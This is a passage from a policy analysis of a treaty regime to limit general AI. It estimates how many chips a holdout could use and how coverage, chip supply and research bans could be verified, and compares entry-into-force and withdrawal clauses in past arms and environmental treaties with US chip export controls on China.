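A simple formula converts chips into time:

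training time = FLOP needed ÷ (chips outside the regime × useful FLOP per second per chip)

Assume that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second during training. That is about a fifth of an H100's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, because chips spend much of a run waiting for data. If 5% of the chips, or one million, are outside the regime and in one place, together they perform 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second and finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. If only 0.1% are outside, the same run takes about 145 days. Raising coverage from 95% to 99.9% therefore delays the run by less than five months.

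Better algorithms shorten that time without any new chips. If training efficiency triples in a year, which is also an assumption, the holdout needs a third as much computation for the same ability, and the time falls from 145 days to 48. At the 60-fold rate that MIRI later considered possible, it would fall to less than three days. The assumed chip speed is also conservative, since MIRI uses a figure two and a half times as high.

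Newer figures change the answer less than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold amounted to about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies roughly 31 million by mid-2026. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A LessWrong post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that is right, frontier training has already passed Aguirre's proposed cap.

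| Chips outside, out of 31 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (guess for Mythos 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (1.55 million) | 2 days | 9 days | 24 days |
| 0.1% (31,000) | 93 days | 15 months | 3.3 years |

A holdout with 0.1% of the chips would now need 15 months to match Grok 4's training run, because frontier runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that these runs grow about fivefold a year. A freeze would stop that growth among members, but better algorithms would keep shortening the time a holdout needs to match the frozen models.

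Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 0.26% of the world's stock. By Epoch AI's count, that is about as much computing power as the world's largest AI data centre had in August 2024. A regime that covered every other AI chip in the world, including the rest of China's, would have more than 99.7% coverage, yet Horinger could in theory complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in six months.

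The formula also gives the number of chips a regime can leave outside its coverage. To keep a holdout from completing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year, the regime must limit it to about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.13% of the current stock. This assumes that the holdout uses all its chips for one run. Real developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so they would usually take longer.

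### Location, ownership and use

A country's share of compute depends on whether it is measured by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them. Customs records and production data show where they are. By location, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. The 71% and the 72% cover overlapping but different sets of chips, because American companies own data centres abroad and smaller companies own some of the chips in the United States.

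OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Together with xAI, they used only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Adding the main AI laboratories at Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller language models and other services. A regime that monitored only these five leading developers would therefore probably miss more than half the chips on which someone could train a general model.

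Governments can inspect chips on their own territory, give orders to companies based there, and make cloud providers identify their customers. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 50,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia from an American cloud company. If the United States is a party to the regime and Malaysia is not, inspectors may have no right to enter the building, but the US government can order the company to cut off the customer. If a Malaysian company owns the chips, the US government has no such direct control.

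Even the location figures are uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) looked at large clusters instead of individual chips and put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. It cautions that many clusters are available remotely, so their location doesn't show who uses them. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because outsiders can see so little of China's computing infrastructure. The difference between 10% and 15% of today's stock is about 1.5 million chips, nearly 40 times what a regime could safely leave with one holdout.

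If the United States and China both joined, about 18% of the world's compute, or some 5.6 million H100-equivalents at mid-2026 levels, would still be in other countries. American companies own some of it, and the US government could order them to comply. But a country with only a fiftieth of this outside compute could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over four months if nobody stopped it.

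### How many chips China has

China's total compute is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. Most of the rest came from Huawei chips and from Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with American export rules. The total would be about 1.6 million at the low end of the smuggling range and 2.9 million at the high end.

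Huawei will probably add about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That would bring China's total close to 3 million, before counting this year's imports and the output of other Chinese chipmakers. Estimating China's stock as a tenth of the world's in mid-2026 also gives about 3 million. Neither estimate includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal.

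Whether China had 8% or 12% of the world's compute would make little difference to a tool-only regime, because a project with a thirtieth of China's three million H100-equivalents could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. All three million could finish it in about five days, but nobody in China can connect and use them all, since they belong to many companies and most already have other work.

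Imports could still quickly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce on its own until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so such a sale would roughly double China's stock.

### Who could withhold new chips

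A handful of companies control the production of leading AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia design them. TSMC in Taiwan makes the processors, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Packaging then joins the parts into a single unit. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks processor wafers, HBM and packaging as separate inputs, and a shortage of any one can hold up production.

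An embargo on new chips therefore needs at least the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. South Korea also matters because Samsung runs advanced chip factories and might take orders that TSMC refused. Japan would be a valuable fifth member, since its companies make much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals that chip factories use.

Their leverage is unusually strong now. CNAS, a Washington think tank, finds that chip production can't keep up with demand and that new factories take years to build (CNAS, 2026). A country that lost its place in the queue for chips would struggle to find another supplier.

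Only China could replace much of this chain by itself, though slowly. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes many of their processors. Without ASML's most advanced machines, SMIC probably can't get beyond a process equivalent to 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

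Memory is an even tighter limit. Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of them will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese companies can make more easily. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers, and the stockpile will probably run out this year. In 2025 Huawei's leading chip contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Much of China's "domestic" supply therefore still came from countries that a regime would want as members.

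Huawei would not have to catch up with Nvidia to threaten a tool-only regime. Epoch AI concludes that it won't catch up by 2030, and the evidence for this is strong. Nvidia should ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 25 times Huawei's total. But using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. That would be around 1% of Nvidia's output, but enough to finish a Grok 4-sized training run in about two weeks. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

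These figures probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do today. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Reuters reports that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training of its later V4 model. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" could mean the long initial run or the work that follows it, which takes much less compute. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years but to train on domestic ones, at extra cost, when they have to.

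An embargo would thus hurt China most in the next year or two, while it has few foreign memory chips left and its own production is small. After that, the four supplier states could still keep China far behind the United States in total compute, but they could not alone keep it below the amount needed for a dangerous run, so China's consent matters for chip supply as well as for existing compute.

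### Why chips are easier to check than research

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and someone could hide a data centre almost anywhere. Inspectors would first count the chips, then use cameras to check that none left the building. They could also check the location of new chips by timing their replies to signals from servers around the world, since a distant chip takes longer to reply. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies, so this method needs hardware that resists tampering.

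Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the owner log each job, that inspectors rerun a sample of jobs to check the log, and that the owner then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. On the assumptions above, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 350 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors could leave nearly 40% of them unexplained and still rule out a run of that size there.

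That margin disappears if a cheat can spread one run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training to let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips share a large run. Across all 31 million chips, 350 million chip-hours is only 0.13% of a year's total. Inspectors can't yet track chip-hours, or even the number of chips, that precisely. Epoch AI's high and low estimates of smuggling into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, over 30 times the number that would be safe with one holdout. A regime would have to start with a physical count of chips, which inspectors could begin immediately. Most of the more sophisticated methods still need years of development.

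Restrictions on research are harder to verify because much of it needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, about half of which came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them, so a researcher could do the same work without breaking the rules on chips, and inspectors would find no illegal hardware.

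The need to test ideas at large scale helps inspectors somewhat. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important show their full benefit only in large training runs. A secret group could invent improvements using a few chips, but it would need many more chips to learn which improvements were worth using.

Researchers are harder to count than chips. Scher's estimates of the number of relevant researchers range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is included, with tens of thousands as a reasonable middle figure. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, but Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris. A developer's location is only a rough guide to where its staff might work next. American laboratories employ many foreigners, including the Anthropic staff whom the June export order barred from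 using their own company's models. If their home countries stayed outside the regime, these researchers could take their knowledge there.

The percentage of researchers covered is also a misleading measure. Suppose the world has 20,000 researchers who could advance general AI and a regime covers 99% of them. The other 200 could staff a small laboratory and build on everything published before the ban. Whether 200 people would be enough depends on who they are, so it can't be judged from their number.

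Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research. Most resemble police and intelligence work more than arms inspection. Governments could reward whistleblowers and offer their families asylum, use AI to screen a company's code for forbidden experiments, or run sting operations to find people willing to join a secret project. Each method would uncover some violations, but none would let governments count research the way inspectors count chips. International searches would probably be the most intrusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

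A ban could work without catching everyone, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. It assumes that people do most of the research. If AI systems come to do most of it instead, a state could copy a capable system thousands of times and hide the copies far more easily than a team of scientists. However, governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they could ethically monitor people.

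### The smallest set of states

| Input | States a regime needs at the start | Main gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Existing compute | The United States, China and any other state with about 40,000 connected H100-equivalents outside those two countries' control | Smuggled chips and runs spread over several sites |
| New chips | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China | Stockpiled chips and parts |
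| Talent | The United States, China, Britain and France, with South Korea close behind | Researchers who move, and small experiments anywhere |

Combining the rows gives seven governments: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and France. The talent row is the least certain, since it reflects where developers are, and other countries also train researchers. States that host large data centres for foreign customers would join the list once inspectors found enough chips there. Malaysia would be an early candidate for closer inspection because in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

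The list grows because a holdout needs fewer chips each year. The next table assumes that training efficiency triples each year, that the world's chip stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, and that members want any holdout to need at least a year to train a model as capable as Grok 4.

| Date | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Most that one holdout can have | Coverage needed with one holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
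| Mid-2026 | 31 million | 40,000 | 99.87% |
| Mid-2027 | 81 million | 13,000 | 99.98% |
| Mid-2028 | 210 million | 4,400 | 99.998% |

Mistral's cluster of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents would become large enough in the autumn of 2027. By mid-2028 a site less than half that size would be enough, and the regime would have to include many states that have never built a strong model. The regime could slow this by buying up old chips and keeping new ones in monitored data centres, but neither measure would stop algorithms from improving.

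If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it would take about seven years before a model trained for up to a year on 16 H100-equivalents, the most that MIRI would leave undeclared, could match Grok 4. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, it would take less than two years. If a ban cut research to a tenth of its present level and progress slowed in proportion, the seven years would become about seventy. Slowing progress that much would require China's participation, because Chinese researchers outside the regime could keep improving the algorithms and publish the results for everyone else.

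## Participation and entry-into-force clauses in technology treaties

Each of the seven governments that a tool-only regime seems to need would want to know who else was joining before it gave anything up. Treaties handle this with an entry-into-force clause, which sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify (give final consent) before anyone's obligations begin. Economists call this a minimum participation clause. Almost all environmental treaties have one, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015).

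### Why states stay out of treaties that would benefit them

No court can force a state into a treaty, so states join only if they find membership worthwhile. Researchers therefore consider a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, conditions that *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls internal and external stability. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett uses a simple model to work out how large such a coalition can be.

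Suppose ten equal states could each give up general AI. Each state that does so loses 3 units of benefit but gives every state, including itself, 1 unit. Giving it up therefore leaves a state 2 units worse off whatever the others do, because it benefits from their restraint either way. So no state gives up general AI and none gains anything, although each would gain 7 units if all ten gave it up.

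Suppose a treaty binds its members only while there are at least four of them. With four members, each gets 4 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 1. If one leaves, the other three are released and the leaver gets nothing, so every member is pivotal. The six outsiders each get 4 at no cost. An outsider that joined as the fifth member would net only 2, so nobody else joins. Every state would prefer to be one of the six outsiders, and Barrett compares the choice to a game of chicken.

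With a threshold of ten, each of the ten states would gain 7, but any one of them could block the treaty. The threat to abandon the treaty unless all ten ratify is also weak. If nine ratify and the tenth refuses, the nine could still gain 6 each by going ahead, and the tenth would get 9 instead of 7. If the tenth expects them to go ahead, it should refuse. Barrett therefore counts only thresholds that the remaining states would enforce. Here the highest is four, because three states would gain nothing by going ahead.

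A treaty can credibly set a higher participation threshold when restraint requires each state to give up more. If each state gave up 149 units instead of 3, a treaty among 150 states could hold, but each would gain only 1. Barrett concludes that states can sustain the widest cooperation when it benefits them least.

### When one release undoes everyone's restraint

The example assumes that benefits add up, so restraint by four states brings four times the benefit of restraint by one. That may be wrong for open weights, because if a single offshore release gives everyone a general agent, the restraint of the other nine states could bring no benefit. The table compares the two assumptions.

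| Who restrains itself | If benefits add up | If one release undoes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 for all | 0 for all |
| Four states | 1 for each member, 4 for each outsider | −3 for each member, 0 for each outsider |
| Nine states | 6 for each member, 9 for the outsider | −3 for each member, 0 for the outsider |
| All ten | 7 for all | 7 for all |

In the last column, the tenth state loses 7 by refusing, because the other nine then show no restraint for it to benefit from. Those nine would each lose 3 by going ahead without it, so their threat to wait is believable and a threshold of ten makes sense.

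Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives the eradication of smallpox as a real case of this kind. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed, the disease would have survived. But Somalia had nothing to gain from keeping smallpox, whereas a state might expect to gain a great deal from general AI. If one of the ten states expects to gain 8 by building it, that state will refuse a treaty worth 7, and the other nine will lose 7 each. The nine could easily afford to pay that state a little more than 1 to join, but a state that would have joined for 7 could then claim to expect 8, or even 20, in order to be paid.

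States also have to trust each other more. Under an entry-into-force clause, a government knows which states have ratified, but not whether they will comply. A member gives up 3 for certain and receives 10 only if all nine others comply, so it needs at least a 30% chance that they all will. If the nine decide independently, it must be about 88% sure of each one. Gan shows for two countries that, even with adequate inspections, a treaty makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because neither will hold back if each expects the other to continue.

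*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states, one ahead of the other, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model helps show when a participation clause would be enough to prevent a race. If both states fear catastrophe enough, they pause without a treaty. If they fear it somewhat less, each will pause only if the other does, and a clause that binds neither until both ratify removes the danger of pausing first. Under other conditions, the leader would pause but the follower would race to overtake it, or both would race. A clause can't help in those cases unless something else changes what the states stand to gain or lose.

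Governments also disagree about where the danger begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The results suggest that people cooperate reliably only when uncertainty about the amount needed is below some level between 10% and 30% of that amount. By comparison, proposed limits on AI training range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a million.

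A tool-only regime probably falls between the two columns. One published model could be enough for the criminal group that attacks hospitals, whatever the other states do. But restraint by nine states would still gain time if the tenth were years behind. The more a partial regime can achieve, the less believable its members' threat to wait until every state joins.

### What seven treaties required

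Thresholds in real treaties differ in whether they count states, name them or measure their share of the problem.

| Treaty | What had to happen first | Opened for signature | In force | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 | 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 1987 | 1989 | 1 year, after the first 4 years |
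| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 ratifications | 1993 | 1997 | 90 days |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Ratification by 44 named states | 1996 | Not in force | 6 months |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 ratifications, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 1998 | 2005 | 1 year, after the first 3 years |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 55 ratifications covering 55% of world emissions | 2016 | 2016 | 1 year, after the first 3 years |
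| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 ratifications | 2017 | 2021 | 12 months, longer during a war |

The nuclear test ban treaty comes closest to the threshold of ten. Its drafters named the 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to the Canadian government's *Entry into Force (EIF) of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. India objected to being on the list and blocked agreement on the text in 1996, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly instead. By March 2026, 178 states had ratified, but only 35 of the 44, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). Of the other nine, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. *Annex 2 States* lists five that signed without ratifying: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel. Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in 2023, pointing out that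 the United States had never ratified.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets the states that have ratified it meet to discuss how to speed up its entry into force, but they cannot waive the requirement that every state listed in Annex 2 ratify first. They have built much of the monitoring system, which has 307 certified facilities and detected North Korea's tests. On-site inspections, however, cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

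The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications to enter into force, and they could come from any states, so neither the United States nor Russia could block it. Hungary supplied the 65th in October 1996, and the treaty took effect 180 days later. American chemical companies wanted the United States to join because members would restrict trade in some chemicals with outsiders. A late joiner would also have missed the founding decisions. The United States and China ratified four days before the treaty took effect, and Russia followed in November. In this case, the modest threshold put more pressure on the great powers than requiring their ratification would have, though all three had already signed and the United States had begun destroying its stockpile.

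A treaty that requires only a set number of ratifications can also enter into force without any of the states whose participation matters most. The 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty reached 50 ratifications in a little over three years without a single nuclear-armed state. It binds its members and may strengthen the stigma against nuclear weapons, but it has not led to the removal of any warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by requiring the two superpowers to ratify, which was easy to achieve because they had largely written the treaty and could keep their own weapons. China and France did not join until 1992.

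Kyoto's emissions rule gave Russia unexpected power. The United States, which produced about 36% of the relevant emissions, refused to join in 2001. The remaining industrialised states could not reach the 55% threshold without Russia, which produced about 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had backed its entry into the World Trade Organization. It gave up little by ratifying, since its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry and were far below its limit.

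The Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force rule brought it into effect but gave states no reason to keep their promises. Canada was more than 30% over its limit when *Resources* described the problem, and it announced its withdrawal in 2011. The Paris Agreement used a similar rule and came into force less than a year after adoption, largely because each state chose its own target. A ban on general AI couldn't let states choose their own limits in this way.

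### How the Montreal Protocol brought in outsiders

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals such as CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol met the entry-into-force threshold given in UNEP's *Article 16* and took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989. The threshold contributed little to the protocol's success. Barrett argues that the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its cost that each industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* contrasts the US Senate's unanimous approval of the protocol with the 95–0 vote that President George W. Bush later cited against the Kyoto Protocol.

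It was harder to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to them. The protocol did this partly by restricting trade. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to non-members from 1993. Later bans covered products that contained the chemicals. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and refuse subsidies and credit for plants. But a non-member could trade as if it had joined if it obeyed the rules and supplied data to prove it.

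In the ten-state example, trade limits can turn a small coalition into a universal one. Suppose each member's limits reduce an outsider's payoff by half a point. With five members, an outsider gains 5 points from their restraint and loses 2.5 in trade, for a net of 2.5. It would get 3 by joining as the sixth member. The remaining states therefore all join, and no member gains by leaving. No state would start alone, so the treaty still needs a threshold, but five members are enough. *Earth stewardship* describes the general effect as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

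States must also be willing to impose trade restrictions. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) explains that trade sanctions usually hurt both sides, so outsiders may doubt that members will impose them. The Montreal Protocol's sanctions on ozone-depleting substances were credible because members feared that production would move abroad, and an import ban protected them from that. The threat of sanctions also worked on members, including Russia when it warned that it would miss its obligations.

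Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage and could reasonably object to sanctions for not repairing it, so in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett thinks the payments made the sanctions fairer but also changed what the treaty had to enforce, since rich countries now had to keep paying.

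### Whether these tools work on model files

Trade limits are better suited to AI chips, which most holdouts have to import, than to model weights. A ban on exporting chips costs the sellers revenue, which the Montreal Protocol's import bans did not. Chipmakers can sell to other buyers while demand exceeds supply, so the threat of a ban is more believable now than it would be in a slump.

Weights are harder to exclude because a developer can publish them without selling anything. Banning downloads of a free model takes no direct revenue from the publisher, though it may reduce the publisher's later sales of services. Smuggling is also far more damaging because a single model file can be copied to supply everybody. Smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, but each cylinder could refill only so many air conditioners.

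Members could try to restrict the outsider's other exports, such as cars designed with a forbidden model. Members of the Montreal Protocol faced the same question about goods made with CFCs but not containing them. They had to study whether a ban was feasible, and as Barrett notes, they never imposed one. Telling which model had helped to design a car would be at least as hard as telling whether a product had been made with CFCs.

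The sums at stake are also larger. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. Those figures measure different things, and he puts the real difference at perhaps thirtyfold. But he also points out that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the state that built it, which wasn't true of a CFC factory. A government that believes this has a reason to join besides money from a fund.

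For the others, payment would have to make up for lost expected profits and power as well as the cost of new equipment. A fund might persuade a small country with one data centre, but it is unlikely to persuade China. Access to technology may work better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and a tool-only treaty could similarly offer supervised chips and the best permitted tools. A state that is ahead in AI may also want better terms than one that is behind. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that even a state with an 80% chance of winning a race might gain by joining an agreement on equal terms, and suggests that the state behind could offer concessions if the leader would not gain.

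Rewarding states for stopping AI projects also gives them a reason to start new ones. A treaty could reduce this incentive by paying only for chips and projects that existed before a fixed date. Paying a developer to stop would still not withdraw model weights it had already published.

### Three possible clauses for a tool-only treaty

The simplest clause would name the states that must accept the treaty before it takes effect. The obligations might begin 90 days after the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and France had all accepted them. This would reassure each government that its main rivals were bound, but it would repeat the test ban treaty's mistake of letting any one named state block entry into force. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of accepting, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept would be 48%. Taiwan could not easily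 ratify alongside China, so it would need something like the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that obey the rules. The list would also soon be out of date, as smaller clusters became able to train dangerous models. Letting the parties waive one missing acceptance after two years would prevent a permanent veto, but a state that expected the waiver could wait for it.

A clause based on compute might require members to host, together, 95% of the world's AI chips before the treaty takes effect. With an 80% threshold, the treaty could take effect without China, while a 95% threshold would require both China and the United States. But the remaining 5% of chips could still complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in nine days, so the clause would also need to require that no state outside the treaty have more than about 40,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to verify that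 limit without access to those states, and the safe limit would fall each year.

Governments would also argue over the shares. The Kyoto and Montreal protocols avoided much of this dispute by using figures from a past year. That method works badly for a stock of chips that grows 2.6-fold annually, because the chips counted in mid-2026 would make up only 38% of the total a year later.

The third possibility is to base entry into force on chip supply, so that the treaty would begin once the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands had joined. Scher guesses that about three factories make nearly all the processors for AI chips, so inspectors would have few places to watch. China could not block the treaty by staying out, but it would keep roughly three million H100-equivalents and its own growing production. The United States would be very unlikely to give up general AI on those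 terms.

A state that rejects a ban on training might still agree to count chips. A treaty could therefore begin in two stages, with the four supplier states tracking new chips first and the training ban starting only when China had joined and no outsider had too many chips. The Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent because a member that rejects the controls on one chemical counts as an outsider for trade in that chemical. A state that accepted chip tracking but refused a lower training limit could likewise lose some benefits and keep others. The danger is that the treaty would never leave its first stage. Members would then have a record of new chips while general AI continued to advance, much as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has monitoring stations but has not entered into force.

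### Leaving the treaty

In the ten-state example, the threshold of four holds only because the treaty lapses when a member leaves. If the other three stayed bound, a member would get 3 instead of 1 by leaving. Real treaties rarely lapse this way. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number required for it to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise.

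A tool-only treaty could include a lapse clause, but then one member's departure would free all the others to build general AI. A milder version would let members suspend the ban after a named event, such as proof that a state outside the treaty had trained a model above the limit. This might make governments more willing to sign, but it would also let one outside state trigger the ban's suspension for every member when they most needed to keep the number of such models small.

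Most arms treaties let a state leave by giving notice if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it revived the withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that it owed only one more day's notice, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

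The usual notice periods for leaving a treaty are too short for AI. A state with a million H100-equivalents could complete six training runs the size of Grok 4's during the 90 days' notice that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. In MIRI's draft, the rule that a departing state must give up its large clusters matters more than the 12 months' notice. But a government that has decided to build general AI may refuse to give them up, and the other members would be left with sanctions or force.

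Barrett is more hopeful about members that stay in and cheat. He argues that leaving is the most serious breach a state can commit, so a treaty strong enough to prevent departures can prevent smaller violations without further measures. But his model assumes that every state can see what the others do. A state that secretly trains an AI model keeps both the model and the benefits of membership, so members of a tool-only treaty would have to pay for inspections even if none of them wanted to leave.

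A member that leaves and later returns would cause another problem. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Each absence affected its emissions for a limited time. If a state left a tool-only treaty for a year and published the weights of a general model, other people would still have copies after the state rejoined. The treaty could require a returning state to surrender chips or accept stricter inspections, which might discourage the next government from doing the same.

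## Pressure on states and developers that stay outside

A treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to sign it. Members can still try to slow that state by denying it chips, punishing its companies or threatening its data centres. They can also offer it incentives to keep its most dangerous models private. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and although it does so to stay ahead in AI rather than to enforce a ban, its experience shows what such pressure achieves and what its drawbacks are.

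### Chip sales to China

On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and buyers had to disclose who would use the chips remotely. Each chip also had to pass through a laboratory in the United States, which let the government collect a 25% tariff.

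Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, which would have raised its stock of computing power by about a third. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

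Much of the resistance came from Beijing, where officials reportedly approved imports selectively and made some buyers purchase Chinese chips as well. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

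On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026), although the US government had approved the sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). A later chief executive could reverse the decision, and the January policy also covers comparable chips from other companies.

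### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A developer can also train a model without importing chips, by renting them from a cloud company. Tang and Tran call this the path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy the chips. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring cloud services under export-control law. Supporters point out that a cloud company already measures its customers' use and can cut them off at once, which nobody can do with a chip that has left the country. The main worry is that customers would move to providers beyond American control.

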